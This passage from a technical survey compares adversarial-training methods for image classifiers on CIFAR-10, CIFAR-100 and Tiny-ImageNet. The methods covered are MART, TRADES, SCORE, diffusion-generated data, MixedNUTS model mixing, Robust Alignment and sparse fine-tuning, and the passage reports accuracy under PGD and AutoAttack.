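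Their method, MART, combines both penalties. For every image it finds the perturbation that most raises the cross-entropy, as standard adversarial training does, and minimises

$$\mathrm{BCE}(x', y) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),\, p(x')\big) \cdot \big(1 - p_y(x)\big).$$

The first term of MART's loss is the cross-entropy on the perturbed image plus a penalty when a single wrong class has a high probability. $\lambda$ multiplies the penalty for a changed output, whereas TRADES divides by it. The last factor is one minus the probability of the recorded label on the unchanged image, so the penalty for a changed output has nine times as much weight when that probability is 10% as when it is 90%. The first term still pushes the prediction on the perturbed image towards the recorded label, so the method does more than keep wrong predictions the same under perturbation.

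In the original tests, MART had 83.07% standard accuracy and 55.57% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 82.90% and 50.25% for TRADES. Those tests predate AutoAttack. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, retrained all three methods with shared code and averaged three runs on CIFAR-10:

| Method | ResNet-18, standard accuracy | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10, standard accuracy | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack |
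|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.9% | 46.7% | 87.5% | 51.0% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% | 85.4% | 51.9% |
| MART | 77.9% | 46.7% | 82.8% | 50.9% |

In this comparison, TRADES had about 0.9 points higher robust accuracy than standard adversarial training and two to three points lower standard accuracy. MART had the highest accuracy of the three under PGD on both networks, but this advantage disappeared under AutoAttack, and its standard accuracy was about five points lower than that of standard adversarial training. The retrained MART models had lower standard accuracy than the original model, so different settings may explain part of that gap. On Tiny-ImageNet with the larger network, MART still led by one point under AutoAttack but again had lower standard accuracy.

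### A target that does not penalise the ideal classifier

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute part of the trade-off to the target used in adversarial training. Suppose an image has a 90% probability of being a cat, and a slightly perturbed version has a 60% probability. An ideal network would output these probabilities, but the usual training loss compares both outputs with 90%. It therefore penalises the ideal network and can favour one whose output changes too little. Their replacement, SCORE (self-consistent robust error), compares the output at each perturbed image with the true probabilities at that image, so the ideal network has a SCORE of zero. SCORE resembles the error-region definition but uses probabilities instead of single answers.

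Nobody knows the true probabilities at perturbed images, so a training program cannot compute SCORE. Pang and colleagues bound it with the triangle inequality instead. Let $M$ be the usual robust loss, measured with a distance between probability lists. Let $C$ be the average, over inputs, of the largest distance between the true probabilities at the input and at any point in its ball. Then

$$|M - C| \;\leq\; \mathrm{SCORE} \;\leq\; M + C.$$

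Lowering $M$ helps at first because it lowers the upper bound. But once $M$ falls below $C$, the network is smoother than the true probabilities, and lowering $M$ further raises the lower bound. In a one-dimensional example with $C \approx 0.12$, SCORE fell until $M$ reached about that value, then rose. Pang and colleagues suggest that this contributes to robust overfitting.

In practice, they replace the KL divergence with the squared difference between probabilities, which fits the theory and trains better than a plain distance. Compared with a matched TRADES baseline, this raised the standard accuracy of an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network from 81.47% to 83.50% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.44%, averaged over five runs. The gain under AutoAttack is about as large as the variation between runs.

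These results do not show that a badly chosen target causes the trade-off on CIFAR-10. The modified method still minimises a version of $M$, not SCORE. The classes in CIFAR-10 also seem to overlap very little, so $C$ is probably small and the ideal network would hardly be penalised. Pang and colleagues note that if the most probable label never changes within the ball, the ideal network already has the lowest robust error under the usual definition. They also expect some trade-off to remain when training data are limited.

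### Adding generated images

Generated images have brought much larger gains. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures. For CIFAR-10, they used a model trained only on the dataset's own training images. They generated pictures of a given class and labeled them with that class. They then trained WideResNets with TRADES on a mixture of real and generated images, keeping the number of images per training round the same.

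| Generated images | Best standard accuracy | AutoAttack, best round | AutoAttack, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 88.2% | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 91.2% | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Adding generated images to the training data lowers both errors on the same network, with robust error measured under a strong attack. Without these images, robust accuracy drops nine points by the end of training because of robust overfitting. A million generated images eliminate this overfitting. Adding more helps little unless the network is larger or trains for longer. With 50 million generated images, a 70-layer network reached 93.25% standard accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy.

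Image quality also affects both standard and robust accuracy. Images generated in five steps resembled real ones much less closely than those generated in 20. Training on a million of the five-step images gave 88.9% standard and 57.8% robust accuracy, compared with 91.1% and 63.4% for the 20-step images.

With a million generated images, raising the TRADES weight still reduces robust error at the expense of standard error, but over a narrower range. Raising it from 2 to 5 lowered standard accuracy from 92.46% to 91.12% and raised robust accuracy from 62.32% to 63.35%. Raising it to 8 lowered both accuracies. Too high a weight also lowered both for the transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues.

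Diffusion models can also help without generating training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that aligning a classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model consistently improved adversarial training across several datasets.

### Combining an accurate network with a robust one

A different approach mixes the outputs of a robust network and an accurate network without changing either network. If the mixture gives the robust network's probabilities a weight of 0.8 and the accurate network's a weight of 0.2, the accurate network can shift the difference between two classes' probabilities by at most 0.2. When the robust network's top class leads every other class by more than 0.25, the robust network contributes more than $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$ to each difference, so the accurate network cannot change the prediction.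 In general, with a weight of $\alpha$ on the robust network, the lead must exceed $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$.

Mixing works best if the robust network is confident when it is right, even under attack, and less confident when it is wrong. The accurate network can then correct the robust network's mistakes on unchanged images without giving an attacker much influence on other predictions. *MixedNUTS* (2024) increases this difference in confidence by applying a nonlinear function to the networks' scores before mixing them. It sets the function's parameters by grid search, so neither network needs retraining. An earlier version, adaptive smoothing, instead trains an additional network to set the mixing weight for each image.

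On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS reaches 95.19% standard accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy, and the version with the additional network reaches 95.23% and 68.06%. The 70-layer network trained on generated images has 1.9 points lower standard accuracy than MixedNUTS and 1.0 point higher robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS reaches 83.08% standard and 41.80% robust accuracy, while a network with the same design and training as the 70-layer one reaches 75.22% and 42.67%. The comparison favours MixedNUTS on unchanged images because its accurate networks learned from large outside datasets.

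The decomposition of robust error explains this pattern. Compared with the single network on CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS lowers standard error from 6.8% to 4.8% but raises boundary error from 22.6% to 25.5%. When only the accurate network classifies an image correctly, the mixture may also be correct, but an attacker can usually change its answer. Mixing therefore reduces standard error but leaves robust error nearly unchanged.

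A fair test must attack the mixture as a whole, because a perturbation aimed only at the accurate network may leave the robust one unaffected and make the mixture look too strong. Even an attack on the whole mixture can miss failures if the mixing step makes gradients less useful. Croce and Hein reduced the robust accuracy of one randomized ensemble from a reported 51.48% to 45.56%. The tailored attack on MeanSparse similarly erased its apparent gain. The mixture is certain to resist every attack only on images where the robust network keeps the required lead for the right class throughout the ball.

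### Robust Alignment and sparse fine-tuning

Wang, Ye and colleagues studied training images that the network classifies correctly but that a perturbation a tenth of the usual size can make it misclassify. They found that perturbing these images less during adversarial training barely changed robust accuracy but could improve standard accuracy, so their method, Robust Alignment, does this. It also makes two altered copies of each image, attacks both, and blends the results. It then trains the network so that its output on the blend matches the same blend of its outputs on the unattacked copies.

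On the 18-layer network, Robust Alignment reached 83.69% standard accuracy and 47.94% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. These were 0.8 and 1.2 points higher than standard adversarial training achieved with the same code. But an older method that also compares two altered copies of each image reached 83.42% and 47.72%, and the difference between the two methods is no larger than the variation between runs. On the WideResNet, Robust Alignment matched the standard accuracy of standard adversarial training and improved robust accuracy by 0.8 points, but its robust accuracy was 0.1 points below that of TRADES.

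The choice of baseline matters more than these gains. Pang and colleagues' version of standard adversarial training had 48.39% robust accuracy on the same 18-layer design, 1.7 points more than the version in the Robust Alignment comparison and slightly more than Robust Alignment itself. Adding the new method to a stronger one is a better test. When Wang, Ye and colleagues added their method to ReBAT, a method from 2023, they found a consistent but small improvement on CIFAR-10, with standard accuracy rising from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%.

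Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, start from a Vision Transformer pretrained on ordinary photographs. When they trained it adversarially, 5% of its parameters accounted for 67.7% of the accumulated gradient. Their method runs one round of adversarial training to find the parameters with the largest gradients, then updates only those.

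| Adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | Parameters updated | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 85.2 million | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.51% | 38.63% |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 3.1 million | 82.55% | 41.61% |

Sparse fine-tuning lowers both errors compared with LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains small added matrices. Compared with updating the full network, it raises standard error by 2.5 points and lowers robust error by less than half a point. With the TRADES loss, it instead lowers standard error by 0.8 points and raises robust error by 0.3 points relative to full updating. On two other transformers, a smaller one and one with a different design, both errors were higher than with full updating. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not remove the trade-off. Its clearest benefit is lower peak memory use, 5.6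 GiB instead of 6.6, but it does not reduce training time.
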